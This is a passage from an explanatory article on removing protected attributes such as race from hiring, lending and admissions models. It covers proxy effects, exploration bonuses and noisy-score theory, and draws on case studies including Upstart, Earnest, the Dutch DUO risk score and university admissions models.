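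The most likely explanation is that the increase is relative. The chart behind this claim plots coefficients from a regression that relates each applicant's change in bonus to their demographic group, with controls for application year, management level and job family. Each coefficient compares one group's average change with that of other applicants. If everyone's bonus fell and Asian applicants' bonuses fell least, the Asian coefficient would be positive.

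The two models' training data may also have drifted apart, because each model learned from the applicants it picked whom recruiters had also interviewed. With different data, a blind bonus could in principle be higher than an aware one. But the drift was probably small. If a model's picks overlapped with the recruiters' choices only by chance, it would have gained about 130 new outcomes in 16 months, compared with the 2,617 interviewees available at the start. The drift may also have lowered the blind bonuses for Asian applicants, because the blind model picked more of them, and more data on similar people should have made their bonuses smaller.

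Some bonuses would also differ by chance from the first round onward if the aware and blind models drew different balanced samples for training. The penalty on large weights could raise some blind bonuses above the aware ones, but only if it entered the bonus calculation and was stronger in one model than in the other.

None of this changes who was selected. Because the number of interviews is fixed, a group whose bonus falls less than everyone else's gains just as it would if its bonus rose. But saying that the model's uncertainty about Asian applicants increased suggests something quite different about blinding than saying that the model stopped adding a bonus for other applicants' rarity.

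### When an aware model penalises uncertainty

The aware UCB model favoured Black and Hispanic applicants partly because it had less data on people like them. Many aware selectors would do the opposite. An employer that knows its estimates for one group are unreliable may trust them less and pass over the group's strongest candidates.

Emelianov and colleagues analyse this case with a simple model. Every candidate has a true quality that the selector cannot see, and a score equal to that quality plus random noise. In the basic version, the two groups have the same range of true quality and neither group's scores are biased. The only difference is that one group's scores are noisier. This could happen because a test measures that group less consistently, or because the selector has less experience judging its members, as a college may have with applicants from foreign schools.

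A blind selector picks the highest scores without adjusting for how noisy each group's scores are. If fewer than half the candidates get places, it selects the noisier group at a higher rate, because noise pushes more of that group's scores to the extremes. Some of the candidates it selects from that group are excellent, while others scored high by luck. If more than half get places, it selects the noisier group at a lower rate, because that group also has more of the very low scores.

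An aware selector who knows how noisy the scores are can correct for luck by pulling each score towards the average:

estimated quality = average + k × (score − average), where k = η² ÷ (η² + σ²)

Here η² is the variance of true quality and σ² is the variance of the noise in that group's scores. Suppose the standard deviation of true quality is 1, and that of the noise is 1 in one group and 0.5 in the other. Then k is 0.5 for the noisier group and 0.8 for the other. A score two points above average counts as 1.0 for a candidate from the noisier group and 1.6 for one from the other. Very few candidates from the noisier group can now reach a high cut-off.

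The table applies these numbers to two groups of equal size, with places for 10% of candidates overall. Quality is in standard deviations above the average candidate. The last row adds an exploration bonus to the discounted estimate, equal to 1.96 times the remaining uncertainty about each candidate. This row is not part of Emelianov and colleagues' theory.

| Selector | Noisier group selected | Other group selected | Average true quality |
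|---|---|---|---|
| Blind, takes scores at face value | 12.6% | 7.4% | 1.36 |
| Aware, discounts noisy scores | 7.4% | 12.6% | 1.42 |
| Aware, with equal selection rates | 10.0% | 10.0% | 1.41 |
| Aware, with an exploration bonus | 12.9% | 7.1% | 1.35 |

The discounting selector and the exploring selector both use each candidate's group membership, but in opposite ways. Blinding the discounting selector would raise the noisier group's selection rate from 7.4% to 12.6%. Blinding the exploring selector would lower it, though only from 12.9% to 12.6% here, because a blind selector that doesn't adjust for noise in the scores also over-selects this group. The direction of the effect therefore depends on whether the aware model penalized or rewarded uncertainty, and can't be predicted just from knowing that a group is small or unfamiliar.

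The exploring selector does worst in the quality column because it has nothing to learn. The noise is in each candidate's own score, so selecting more people from the noisier group does not make the next person's score more accurate. An exploration bonus makes sense in the résumé-screening model, where the uncertainty is about the weights on different characteristics and every new outcome helps to estimate them. Real applicants come with both kinds of uncertainty, and an employer may find it hard to tell the two apart.

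Emelianov and colleagues argue that when the uncertainty comes from a shortage of data, estimates for the minority group will usually be noisier, and the discounting selector is the natural point of comparison. This is close to the economist Edmund Phelps's explanation of racial wage inequality. If employers pay workers their expected productivity and find one group's productivity harder to judge, high-scoring workers from that group earn less than equally high-scoring workers from the other. The blind selector better describes cases where the rules prevent selectors from using group information, such as some college admissions based on standardised tests.

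They also proved that requiring equal selection rates always improves the blind selector's choices in the basic model, as the table illustrates. If scores are biased or the groups really differ, the requirement can make those choices worse. It can never improve on the discounting selector, which already makes the best use of the available information.

Interviews also matter, because they reveal more about candidates before the final decision. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) studied a selector that draws up a shortlist from noisy scores and then observes the true quality of everyone on it. Compared with a blind shortlist, selecting from each group at equal rates improved the final choices when the shortlist was only slightly longer than the number of places, and also when it was very long. At lengths in between, equal rates could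 make the final choices worse, but by much less than they improved them at other lengths. One plausible reason for the improvement is that an uncertain candidate can be worth interviewing, since the employer can turn down those who disappoint and keep those who turn out to be excellent. This gives an employer a reason to interview uncertain applicants even if it learns nothing that helps with later ones.

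All these calculations treat applicants' files as fixed, but applicants may change them in response to the selection rule. *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (Emelianov, Gast and Loiseau, 2022) extends the theory of unequal noise to candidates who respond strategically. One very easy response to the aware UCB model is to decline to state one's race. About 7% of the firm's applicants gave no information on race, and the model has separate inputs for people who decline to answer and people whose answer is missing. By the rough calculation used earlier, a characteristic shared by 7% of people adds about 13 ÷ n to B², while being Asian adds 0.8 ÷ n. An Asian applicant who understood the bonus could raise it by declining to answer, although the model's prediction for people who decline might be lower. The answer would make no difference under the blind model, which doesn't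 use race.

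## How the school attended stands in for a removed attribute

Removing a protected attribute changes an applicant's predicted outcome as well as their exploration bonus. If the attribute helped with prediction, training without it changes the weights on other inputs that correlate with it. The school an applicant attended is often one of these inputs, because schools differ a lot in who attends them, and employers and lenders also have ordinary reasons to care which one an applicant went to.

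### How the weight on a school changes

Suppose an employer uses a linear regression to predict whether it would hire each applicant. Let s be 1 for graduates of one particular school and 0 for everyone else, and let g be 1 for members of a protected group and 0 for everyone else. The aware model is:

outcome = a + βs + γg

Here a is the chance of being hired for a non-member from elsewhere, β is how much attending the school adds to that chance, and γ is the difference in that chance between members and non-members with the same schooling. If γ is negative, the arithmetic is the same whether the reason is that the employer is biased, that members had fewer opportunities, or that something relevant is missing from the file.

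The blind model doesn't have g, but the school gives some information about it. Let p be the share of members among people from elsewhere, and let δ be how much higher that share is at the school. The average value of g is then p + δs. Putting this in place of g gives the blind model:

outcome = (a + γp) + (β + γδ)s

The school's coefficient has changed from β to β + γδ. Statisticians call the difference omitted-variable bias.

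In an example where a = 0.30, β = 0.05 and γ = −0.10, members are 80% of the school's graduates and 20% of everyone else, so δ is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. When the employer removes g, the school's coefficient falls from 0.05 to 0.05 − 0.10 × 0.6 = −0.01.

| Applicant | Aware prediction | Blind prediction | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-member, the school | 35% | 27% | −8 points |
| Non-member, elsewhere | 30% | 28% | −2 points |
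| Member, the school | 25% | 27% | +2 points |
| Member, elsewhere | 20% | 28% | +8 points |

The blind model predicts a 27% chance of being hired for the school's graduates and 28% for other applicants, even though attending the school raises everyone's chance by five percentage points. These predictions match the share of each group that the firm would hire. But if the aware model is correct, they are wrong for all four combinations of school attendance and the removed attribute.

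Members gain from blinding as a group, but members from elsewhere gain four times as much as the school's graduates. Among members, blinding moves the school's graduates from five points ahead of the others to one point behind. Non-members from the school fall from the highest prediction of any group to the joint lowest.

In the aware model, each member bears the full 10-point penalty and non-members bear none. In the blind model, everyone bears the penalty in proportion to the share of members at their school, so applicants lose 8 points at the school and 2 points elsewhere. Blinding therefore shifts the penalty within groups as well as between them.

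Each person's prediction changes by −γ × e, where e is the same residual that determines how much exploration bonus they lose. For a rare group with a negative γ, members' predictions rise but their bonuses fall.

How much of the penalty remains depends on how well the other inputs predict group membership. Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants attended the school, including half of the 320 group members. Members who attended lose 8 points and the rest lose 2, for an average of 5. The 680 non-members lose about 2.4 points on average, because only 40 of them attended. The difference is 2.6 points, about a quarter of the original 10-point gap. This fraction always equals R², the share of the variation in group membership that the other inputs explain. Removing the attribute would change nothing if those inputs identified everyone's group perfectly, whereas if they gave no information about it, everyone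 would lose the same number of points and the penalty would not affect the ranking.

A blind model will also overrate a school that admits few members of a penalised group. If members are rarer there than elsewhere, δ is negative, and a negative γ then raises the school's coefficient. The few members who did attend benefit from the higher coefficient too.

The formula is exact for linear regression. In the logistic regression that Li and colleagues used, weights shift similarly but not by exactly this amount, and the LASSO penalty might set a coefficient as small as −0.01 to zero.

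### The case of a women's college

The best-known hiring example involves gender. Amazon drew wide criticism for a résumé-screening algorithm, since scrapped, that marked applicants down if their résumé contained the word "women". Li and colleagues give the example of a former captain of a women's crew team.

The name of a women's college reveals even more about an applicant's sex than a sports team does, because every graduate lists it on her or his résumé and nearly all graduates are women. Suppose women are a third of the applicants from other schools, and past hiring decisions penalized women by 10 points. Then δ for the women's college is about two-thirds, and a blind model would subtract 6.7 points from the college's coefficient and 3.3 points from everyone's starting score.

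Blinding would reduce the penalty from 10 points to 3.3 for a woman from a mixed university, but a woman from the women's college would still bear all 10. With near-perfect proxies, the people whose files most clearly reveal their group generally get the least relief from a penalty on that group.

### When the same school is worth less to one group

The formula assumes that a school adds the same amount to everyone's prediction, which was apparently not true in the hiring model. The aware UCB model rewarded Asian applicants less than any other group for attending a US college in the *US News* top 50. A blind model can't vary this reward by race, and Li and colleagues found that the relative reward for Asian applicants rose when they removed the attribute.

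Suppose attending a top college adds 2 points to an Asian applicant's score and 6 points to anyone else's, that 60% of the people in the training data are Asian, and that the same share of each group went to a top college. A blind linear model gives everyone the weighted average, 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 6, or 3.6 points. The premium rises by 1.6 points for Asian graduates of top colleges and falls by 2.4 points for other graduates. These changes occur because the blind model has to give both groups the same premium. None of the change comes from the school acting as a proxy for race, since both groups attended top colleges at the same rate.

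In the earlier example, blinding hurt graduates of a school that many members attended, but in the hiring model it helped Asian applicants from highly ranked colleges. These applicants were probably already close to the cut-off, where a small increase in score can shift many places. The same averaging would reduce the premium for groups that the aware model had rewarded more, which may partly explain why White applicants lost so many interviews.

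The evidence for this is fairly indirect, because the chart behind the finding plots the correlation, within each group, between attending a top-50 college and the model's score, not the weight the model gives the college. If Asian graduates of top colleges tended to have less work experience than other Asian applicants, the correlation would be low even if the model gave the college the same weight for everyone. A logistic regression gives everyone the same weight unless its inputs include terms that combine school with race. It is also somewhat unclear what the chart measures, since the main text describes the model's estimates of quality, but the chart's notes refer to UCB scores, which normally include the exploration bonus. Comparing scores for applicants who differ only in race and college would give a much clearer answer.

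### What the blind hiring model still knew

Blinding left the firm's extensive data on applicants' schools in place. Li and colleagues coded whether each applicant had attended a top-25 or top-50 US college, an elite college abroad or a community college. Seven more inputs recorded whether the school was in the United States, China, India, another Asian country, Europe, Latin America, or the Middle East and Africa. Another recorded whether the applicant had attended a university outside the United States.

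Of all applicants, 77% had attended a US college, 23% had studied in India, 7% in China and 5% in Europe. Many had studied in more than one country. If nearly everyone who studied in India or China was Asian, a model could identify about half of the Asian applicants from those two inputs alone. Asian applicants who had studied only in the United States would be much harder to distinguish from others.

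The formula suggests that if the aware model gave a positive weight to being Asian, the blind model would move much of that weight onto having studied in India or China. Applicants with Indian or Chinese degrees would keep most of the benefit, and US-educated Asian applicants would lose more of it. If the weight were negative, US-educated Asian applicants would gain more from blinding than those with Indian or Chinese degrees.

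These inputs are weaker proxies for being Black or Hispanic. The regional inputs identify people who studied in Africa or Latin America, but none of the school inputs that Li and colleagues describe identifies historically Black colleges. A model given the names of individual schools would have a much better proxy for race.

### Lenders that scored the school

Lenders have used school data for years, and US regulators have objected to it for nearly as long. *Use of Educational Data to Make Credit Determinations*, a 2020 review by a group of Democratic US senators, describes this history. New York's attorney general criticised the practice as "educational redlining" in 2007. The main concern was the cohort default rate, a federal measure of how often a school's former students default on their student loans. In 2012 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned that using this rate could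 restrict minority students' access to credit, because they are concentrated at schools where it is high. Two years later the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a bank regulator, took action against Sallie Mae Bank and Navient after finding that their use of the rate in loan pricing broke the law.

A school's average outcome mixes the effect of the school with the effect of who goes there. In the worked example, the school's average hiring rate is 27%. It would be 22% without the school's own contribution and 35% without the group penalty. A lender that scores people by their school's default rate builds in the same mixture, even without any training data.

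Earnest, a company that makes and refinances student loans, included the cohort default rate of an applicant's school in its refinancing model until September 2017. People at the company chose the model's inputs and weights. The default rate produced a sub-score that fed into the overall score, and applicants with higher overall scores got better interest rates. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's settlement document, *Assurance of Discontinuance*, using the default rate penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White applicants, in approvals and loan terms. The document gives no figure for the difference.

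The office also alleged that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact, and that it designed a later model at least partly to reproduce its refinancing decisions. If so, the effect of the default rate could have outlasted its use as an input, because the later model would have learned from decisions the rate had influenced.

Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). It can no longer use the cohort default rate or a school's rank in its models, and it must test the models every year for unequal results. The company denies the allegations, and no court has ruled on them.

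### The dispute over Upstart

Upstart runs a lending platform whose machine-learning model uses education data along with credit history. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, a US campaign group, applied for dozens of loans on its website as an invented borrower. He was always a 24-year-old financial analyst in New York who earned $50,000 a year, and only his college changed (KPBS, 2020). According to the group's summary, *New Report Finds Educational Redlining Penalizes Borrowers Who Attended Community Colleges*, a graduate of Howard University would pay $3,499 more over a five-year loan than a graduate of New York University. About 90% of Howard's students are Black, compared with 6% at New York University, the Student Borrower Protection Center (2020) noted in a later statement.

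This test changes only the borrower's school, so it measures the weight that a blind model puts on the school, which is β + γδ in the formula. It can't show how much of the difference comes from the school itself and how much from its students' group membership. Because it used one invented borrower, it also can't show how much more Black borrowers paid on average.

Upstart's model sorted about 2,900 schools into eight bands by the average test scores of their incoming students, rather than scoring Howard individually. The lowest band had 999 schools and the highest had seven. Other people's test scores therefore counted for or against borrowers, who might have left the school years earlier. The U.S. Senate review argued that grouping schools by test scores raised the same problem as using the cohort default rate, since Black and Hispanic students are concentrated at schools with lower average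 scores.

Upstart disputed the group's conclusions but did not deny that the Howard graduate would pay more. It argued that its model approved more minority borrowers. The senators pointed out that Upstart had compared its model with a hypothetical credit model it had built for testing, and that a model can approve more people while still charging some of them too much. Both sides could be right, because a model that uses school data might be better for Black borrowers than one that relies on credit history alone, but worse for them than a version of the same model that treated schools more fairly.

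Before an independent review began, Upstart replaced test scores with the average income of each school's graduates. It also adjusted the figures so that schools where at least 80% of students belong to one racial group matched other schools on average. Upstart, the campaign group and the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund then appointed a civil rights law firm to monitor the model.

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) explains that a close proxy is usually understood as an input that predicts the outcome solely or largely because it correlates with a protected attribute. The monitor found no input likely to be a close proxy for race, but the model still approved Black applicants at less than 90% of the rate for White applicants, the threshold below which the monitor would look for a fairer alternative. According to Relman Colfax's third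 report (2022), no other group the monitor tested fell below that threshold. Black, Hispanic and female applicants also faced somewhat higher interest rates, but the differences were too small to trigger a search for alternatives.

These findings don't settle the original dispute, because the monitor examined lending in 2021 and 2022, after Upstart had stopped using test scores. They do show that a model can produce a substantial racial gap even when no single input is a close proxy for race. The monitor found an alternative model that would probably have narrowed the gap with an acceptable loss of accuracy, but Upstart had already updated its model by then. When the monitoring ended in March 2024, the two sides still disagreed about how accurate an alternative has to be.

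### Inferring a group from several inputs

Relman Colfax, the monitor, tested Upstart's inputs one at a time. The firm acknowledges that this method could not detect a proxy that a machine-learning model had created by combining inputs.

As an extreme example, suppose equal numbers of applicants come from each combination of two schools, A and B, and two regions, north and south. A group consists of the applicants from school A in the north and those from school B in the south. Half the applicants from each school and half from each region are members, so neither school nor region alone helps predict membership, but the two together identify every member.

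A linear regression with one weight for each school and one for each region could not use this pattern, but a more flexible model could. Real data are rarely this neat, but a lender's model may have hundreds of inputs that can be combined in many ways.

Some of a flexible model's gains may come from finding real patterns, such as a level of debt that is risky only for people with irregular incomes, rather than from guessing people's group. A lender with data on race could separate the two by adding race to both a simple model and a flexible one. Any remaining difference between their predictions could not come from the flexible model's greater ability to infer race, because both models would already have it. A lender without this data can't run the test.

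### Three facts about Dutch students

Dutch students who live away from their parents can get a larger grant, worth about €200 a month more. From 2012 to 2023, the student-finance agency, DUO, used a risk score to look for students who claimed this grant while living at home. It gave higher scores to vocational students, younger students, and those whose address was close to their parents'.

DUO scored more than 350,000 students. According to DutchNews.nl (2024), it based its risk indicators partly on the "experience" of its investigators, who then decided which suspected students to check. The checks included home visits and conversations with neighbours. Almost 10,000 students were accused of fraud.

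The score did not include migration background, but it still selected students with a non-European background more often than others. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues examined whether an auditor could have found this disparity without data on students' backgrounds (*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, 2025). They used records for 298,882 students from 2014 and 2019. Their software starts with all students in one cluster and repeatedly splits the cluster in which high-risk labels vary most. It then uses separate data to check whether differences between clusters are likely to be due to chance.

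The cluster that fared worst under the score contained more vocational students, more people who lived near their parents, and more people aged 15 to 18 or 25 to 50. This profile matched national statistics on students with a non-European background. The software grouped students by the same facts that DUO had used to score them, so it was always likely to find a cluster with high-risk characteristics. The researchers still needed the national statistics to show that the scoring affected one ethnic group more than another, and they present the software as a starting point for human experts.

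Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reported that students of non-European descent received more visits than others even when their risk scores were low. The investigators' choices or some other part of the process must also have added to the disparity, so removing the three inputs would not have been enough to end it.

DUO's case is strong evidence that permitted inputs can carry group information for a long time without anyone noticing. It provides little evidence about what happens when an organisation blinds a model, because there was never a demographics-aware version to compare it with. The government apologised in 2024 for indirect discrimination, the European term for what US law calls disparate impact.

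The Dutch government also decided to reverse every financial penalty resulting from the checks between 2012 and June 2023, because DUO had obtained the underlying information unlawfully. About 10,000 current and former students were due repayments, which were expected to cost €61 million in total, according to Ad Valvas' *First students to receive compensation for discrimination by DUO* (2025). The government has set aside another €80 million to compensate students for the checks themselves, with up to €2,000 for each student, according to Cursor's *Compensation for students DUO discriminated against*.

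### What is lost by deleting every proxy

Most useful inputs carry information about both the protected attribute and the outcome, so an organisation that deleted every input correlated with the attribute would also lose information that helps it predict the outcome. In the worked example, attending the school adds five percentage points to any applicant's chance of being hired. An employer that deleted both group and school would predict 27.8% for every applicant and would have no basis for choosing among them.

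In that example, the blind model loses almost nothing when the school is deleted, because the group penalty had already cancelled out the school's real benefit. But if the school added 20 points instead of five, the blind model would still give its graduates a 14-point advantage, and deleting the school would remove that advantage for all of them, including group members. The employer needs data on group membership during training to separate the school's own contribution from the group effect, and some alternatives to full blinding use such data this way.

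Deleting a proxy such as the school also changes the weights on the remaining inputs, according to the same formula. If the school's graduates tend to have certain majors or first jobs, the model will shift some of the school's weight onto those. Earnest's settlement, for example, bars school rank and the cohort default rate but not degree type, which the company had also used in its models.

Companies in student lending have disagreed about which education data to use. Measure One, which sells a credit-scoring model, told U.S. senators that it excludes both school and major because they could act as proxies. Climb Credit used an applicant's programme of study to estimate their future income, which it compared with their debts. Future income affects whether someone can repay a loan, but women and minority students are unevenly distributed across subjects. The Senate review criticised Climb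 for not testing whether its approach put them at a disadvantage.

School data may matter most for people with little credit history. Relman Colfax's first report on Upstart cites estimates that about 26 million Americans had no credit record and another 19 million had records too limited or too old to produce a score. Black and Hispanic people were more likely than White or Asian people to lack a score. Many people without scores might repay a loan reliably, but a lender that looks only at credit history will usually turn them down, which also keeps them from building a credit history. Information about their education could help the lender identify those likely to repay.

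Traditional credit scores also have a strong disparate impact, so a lender that deletes education data and relies more heavily on credit history might have a larger racial gap. Whether it does depends on how much school data helps people without a credit record and how much it penalises graduates of schools such as Howard. Upstart's comparison with a hypothetical model does not show whether this would happen. A better test would compare approvals and interest rates for each group under the same lending model with and without the school inputs.

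## Admissions models trained on past decisions

Li and colleagues' hiring models predicted whether the firm would hire the applicants its recruiters had chosen to interview. Many admissions models instead predict the selection decision itself. They are trained on past applications and the college's decisions on them, and give the highest scores to new applicants who resemble those the college admitted.

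Training a model to imitate past decisions avoids the selective labels problem, because a college decides on every applicant. There is also far more data to train on, sometimes tens of thousands of files. But such a model can only be checked against the decisions it was trained to imitate. If a college rejected someone who would have done brilliantly there, the rejection still counts as correct.

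If admissions officers gave weight to race, an aware model trained on their decisions will learn to do the same, whether or not race helps to predict how students perform later. A blind model shifts part of that weight onto inputs that correlate with race and loses the rest, as with the group penalty in the school example.

### GRADE at the University of Texas

The computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin was an early user of this kind of model. *GRADE* (Waters and Miikkulainen, 2013) describes a logistic regression trained on 1,467 PhD applications from 2009 to 2012 to predict whether the committee would admit each new applicant. In 2013 the model sorted 588 applicants into 27 likely admits, 148 possible admits and 413 likely rejects. Only the 148 possible admits needed a full review, which took 10 to 30 minutes. For the others, a reviewer could check the model's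 score in about a fifth of the time, and had to do a full review only if they disagreed with it. Waters and Miikkulainen estimate that this cut total reviewing time by 74%.

The applicant's previous university was one of the most important inputs. Faculty members had sorted universities into "elite", "good" and "other", and the model also calculated how often the committee had admitted applicants from each. If the committee had usually rejected a university's graduates, its next applicant got a lower score and was more likely to get only a quick check. A rejection could then become training data for later years.

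When Waters and Miikkulainen gave the model gender, ethnicity and national origin, it put zero weight on all three. They concluded that the committee's decisions reflected academic merit. That conclusion doesn't follow from the zero weights, because GRADE, like the hiring model, used a penalty that drops any input that adds little to the others. If the committee had undervalued graduates of historically Black universities, each university's admission record would already reflect that. Inside Higher Ed reported that critics made a similar point about these universities and women's colleges in December 2020, when a talk by GRADE's creators drew wide attention. Because the weights were zero, the aware and blind versions of GRADE were the same model, and deleting race would not have changed anyone's score.

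The department had stopped using GRADE by the time of the talk. A university spokesperson told Texas Standard that it stopped in early 2020, and the university said the reason was that changes in data and software had made the system hard to maintain. The public criticism came later, so it could not have been the reason.

Race also carried little weight in a model of admission to the School of Science at a large urban university, where decisions rested mainly on grades and test scores. Van Busum and Fang (2024), in *Bias Analysis of AI Models for Undergraduate Student Admissions*, measured how much worse their model performed when they scrambled each input. During the period when the university required tests, test scores had an importance of 0.283 on this measure, compared with 0.003 for being Black. A blind version would probably have ranked applicants similarly.

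### Removing race from a ranking

Race mattered far more at a highly selective, engineering-focused US university. Its admissions office used to sort applications by test scores to decide the reading order, but switched to machine-learning scores after making the tests optional. In *Ending Affirmative Action Harms Diversity Without Improving Academic Merit*, Lee, Harvey and colleagues (2024) obtained 59,833 applications to this university from four admissions cycles. They trained a similar model on the first three cycles and tested it on the 15,540 applications from 2022–23, 5% of which the university accepted.

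The model uses gradient-boosted decision trees, which are small sets of yes-or-no rules built in a long sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. It ranks applicants by their predicted chance of admission, and the admissions office wants to read the top 20% first.

The researchers then retrained the model with some of the inputs removed. One version left out the 12 inputs on race and ethnicity. Another left out only the applicant's intended major, which could affect admission because popular majors have limited space. A third left out 29 inputs that applicants can't control, including race, sex, citizenship, family income, parents' education and type of school.

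The table shows who made the top pool. "Underrepresented minority" (URM) covers Black, Hispanic, Native American and Pacific Islander applicants, but not Asian applicants. The last column gives the share of the pool that the university had admitted or waitlisted.

| | URM | Low-income | First in family to attend college | Admitted or waitlisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 16% | 32% | 20% | 21% |
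| Top pool, all inputs | 53% | 31% | 27% | 47% |
| Top pool, no race | 20% | 26% | 26% | 49% |
| Top pool, no major | 52% | 32% | 29% | 46% |
| Top pool, no uncontrollable inputs | 15% | 16% | 11% | 46% |

Removing race cut the URM share of the top pool by 62%, while removing the intended major hardly changed it. The pool has about 3,100 places, so URM applicants lost roughly 1,000. By these figures, the aware model put about 65% of URM applicants and 11% of other applicants in the top pool. The blind model put 25% of URM applicants and 19% of other applicants there.

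Low-income applicants also lost places when race was removed, because the two groups overlap. Removing the other uncontrollable inputs reduced their share much further, so the race-blind model still gave weight to hardship or to factors correlated with it.

Average test scores in the top pool rose from the 97.0th to the 97.8th percentile, roughly the difference between 1480 and 1490 on the SAT, a US admissions test scored out of 1600. The claim that blinding brings no meaningful gain in academic merit is based on this result. It is fairly persuasive, but about a third of applicants in the test year submitted no scores, and people with low scores have more reason to withhold them, so the average could miss some of the difference between the two pools. The last column of the table is weaker evidence on merit because it measures agreement with the university's own decisions.

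Removing race also lowered the URM share at cut-offs other than 20%, although the gap narrowed as the pool grew.

### How much of a rank is luck?

Lee, Harvey and colleagues also asked how much an applicant's place in the top pool depends on chance. They used a bootstrap, which simulates the chance variation in collecting data. They drew a new training set at random from the original training applications, so some could appear several times and others not at all. They then trained a model on it and ranked the same 2022–23 applicants, repeating the process 1,000 times.

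For each applicant, they calculated self-consistency, the probability that two of these models agree about whether the applicant belongs in the top pool:

self-consistency = 1 − 2M₀M₁ ÷ (M(M − 1))

Here M is the number of models, M₁ the number that put the applicant in the top pool and M₀ the number that don't. Self-consistency is 0.82 if 900 of 1,000 models put the applicant in the top pool, and it falls to its minimum of about 0.5 if the models split evenly. The researchers counted a result as consistent if self-consistency was at least 0.95, which requires about 97.5% of the models to agree.

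| | Aware model | Model without race |
|---|---|---|
| Consistently in the top pool | 9% | 5% |
| Consistently outside it | 60% | 53% |
| Depends on the training sample | 31% | 42% |

The top pool holds 20% of applicants. When the model includes race, more than half of the places in that pool go to people who could easily have missed out with slightly different training data, and the share rises to about three-quarters when race is removed.

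Average inconsistency, which is one minus self-consistency, was 39% higher without race than with it. One likely reason is that including race raised or lowered many applicants' scores substantially, which left fewer of them near the cut-off. Without it, more applicants have similar scores, so small changes in the model's weights can reorder them.

Inconsistency rose for Asian, White, Hispanic, multiracial and Pacific Islander applicants, and for those who did not report their race. It fell slightly for Black applicants, but only because the blind models more reliably left them out of the top pool. Consistency is therefore not always good for the applicant, and a model can be perfectly consistent while ranking people by something irrelevant, such as surname.

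The researchers then mixed 500 aware models with 500 blind ones and measured inconsistency across the whole set. It was 66% higher than among aware models alone and 19% higher than among blind models alone. They describe the increase as arbitrariness added by the policy change, since the applicants' merits had not changed. But the mixed figure reflects both random variation and a systematic shift away from URM applicants, so someone who thinks the old policy was wrong would call part of it a correction.

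The researchers suggest averaging many models to reduce arbitrariness. This would make the rankings more stable, but it would not create more places for the many applicants whose scores are almost the same.

### Can essays and recommendation letters replace race?

A college that removes race still has essays in which applicants may discuss their background. Lee, Thymes and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting Holistic Review in University Admission using Natural Language Processing*, tested whether a model could use such writing to recover the diversity lost by removing race. They used 14,915 applications to a selective US institution from 2022–23. Each included a personal essay, two shorter pieces written for that college and two letters from teachers. Applicants could choose to write about their identity in one of the shorter pieces.

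They trained ten models, with and without 13 inputs on race and gender, and with different combinations of texts. The next table shows who ranked in the top 10%, about 300 people in the test data.

| | URM | Women | Actually admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and gender included, no text | 64.2% | 46.8% | 29.1% |
| Race and gender removed, no text | 16.1% | 45.8% | 19.1% |
| Removed, personal essay added | 16.7% | 41.8% | 18.4% |
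| Removed, college-specific writing added | 20.7% | 41.5% | 21.1% |
| Removed, teachers' letters added | 14.7% | 57.5% | 16.1% |
| Removed, all texts added | 21.4% | 48.1% | 18.7% |

Adding all the texts recovered about five of the 48 percentage points that URM applicants had lost, a gain that was not statistically significant. Teachers' letters had a much larger effect on women's share, presumably because words such as "she" and "her" reveal gender to a model that is supposed to be blind to it. The letters do not reveal race in a comparable way.

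The researchers represented the texts as word counts, with more weight on distinctive words, and as mixtures of 20 broad topics. These methods would miss an applicant's account of growing up in a particular community if it used ordinary words. The study therefore shows that simple text analysis was a poor substitute for race, but not how much a human reader or a modern language model would learn from the same essays.

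The last column falls from 29.1% to 19.1% because the blind model selected fewer of the students whom the college had admitted under a policy that considered race. A model that no longer follows that policy will be worse at predicting its results, so the fall does not mean that the blind model selected worse students.

### Predicting college grades instead

A model that predicts college performance has no such preference to copy. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that a college that cares about equity should still use the most accurate predictions, including those that use race. It can then pursue equity in how it uses the predictions, for example by setting different cut-offs for different groups.

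*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* reports a test using data from a national survey of students who were in eighth grade in 1988. The data cover 4,274 White and 469 Black students who later attended a four-year college. The models used high-school information to predict which students would have a college grade average below 2.75. The researchers then simulated admitted classes in which 14% of students had grades that low. Black students made up 7% of the class selected with race-blind predictions and 19% of the class selected with race-aware predictions.

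With both models, the researchers could set a separate cutoff for Black applicants, so even the blind version used race when filling places. The aware version did better because it ranked students more accurately. High-school results predicted college grades differently for Black and White students, but the blind model could only apply one relationship to both groups. As a result, it rejected some Black students who would have done well and selected others who did worse.

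This is more direct evidence of a downside to blinding than the Cornell rankings by Lee, Harvey and colleagues, because the benefit of using race comes from better prediction. But the dataset is much smaller and older. The selective labels problem also applies here, since only people who went to college have college grades, and 469 Black students is a small sample for estimating separate patterns.

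*Predicting College Freshman GPA* (Sanchez, 2025), a more recent study of college grades, found instead that leaving race and ethnicity out of the predictions introduced no notable bias and might even improve fairness. The report comes from ACT, which sells an admissions test, and it favours models that use ACT scores. Still, the disagreement is a reason not to assume that the 1988 cohort's pattern holds for today's applicants.

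### Blinding a model or ending a preference?

URM applicants made up 51% of the students the engineering university admitted in the test year, but only 21% of those it admitted or waitlisted. The waiting list alone must have been roughly 12% URM. The aware model learned from the admitted group, so its 53% largely reflected the university's affirmative action, the extra consideration it gave to applicants from underrepresented groups.

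The 62% fall is therefore a reasonable estimate of how this ranking would change if a college stopped giving that consideration and changed nothing else. It is much weaker evidence on whether hiding race from a model is harmful in general. In the hiring study, by contrast, the recruiters had given Black applicants less than their share of interviews, and the aware model's extra interviews for them came largely from its exploration bonus.

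Lee, Harvey and colleagues partly addressed this by retraining their models to predict who would be admitted or waitlisted, reasoning that affirmative action probably had less influence on the waiting list. As expected, the aware model then put fewer URM applicants in the top pool, and removing race still reduced their share. Because the new target still included everyone the university had admitted, it did not completely remove the old preference. They also raise the concern that any model trained on those decisions carries forward the effects of affirmative action, even if race is not an input.

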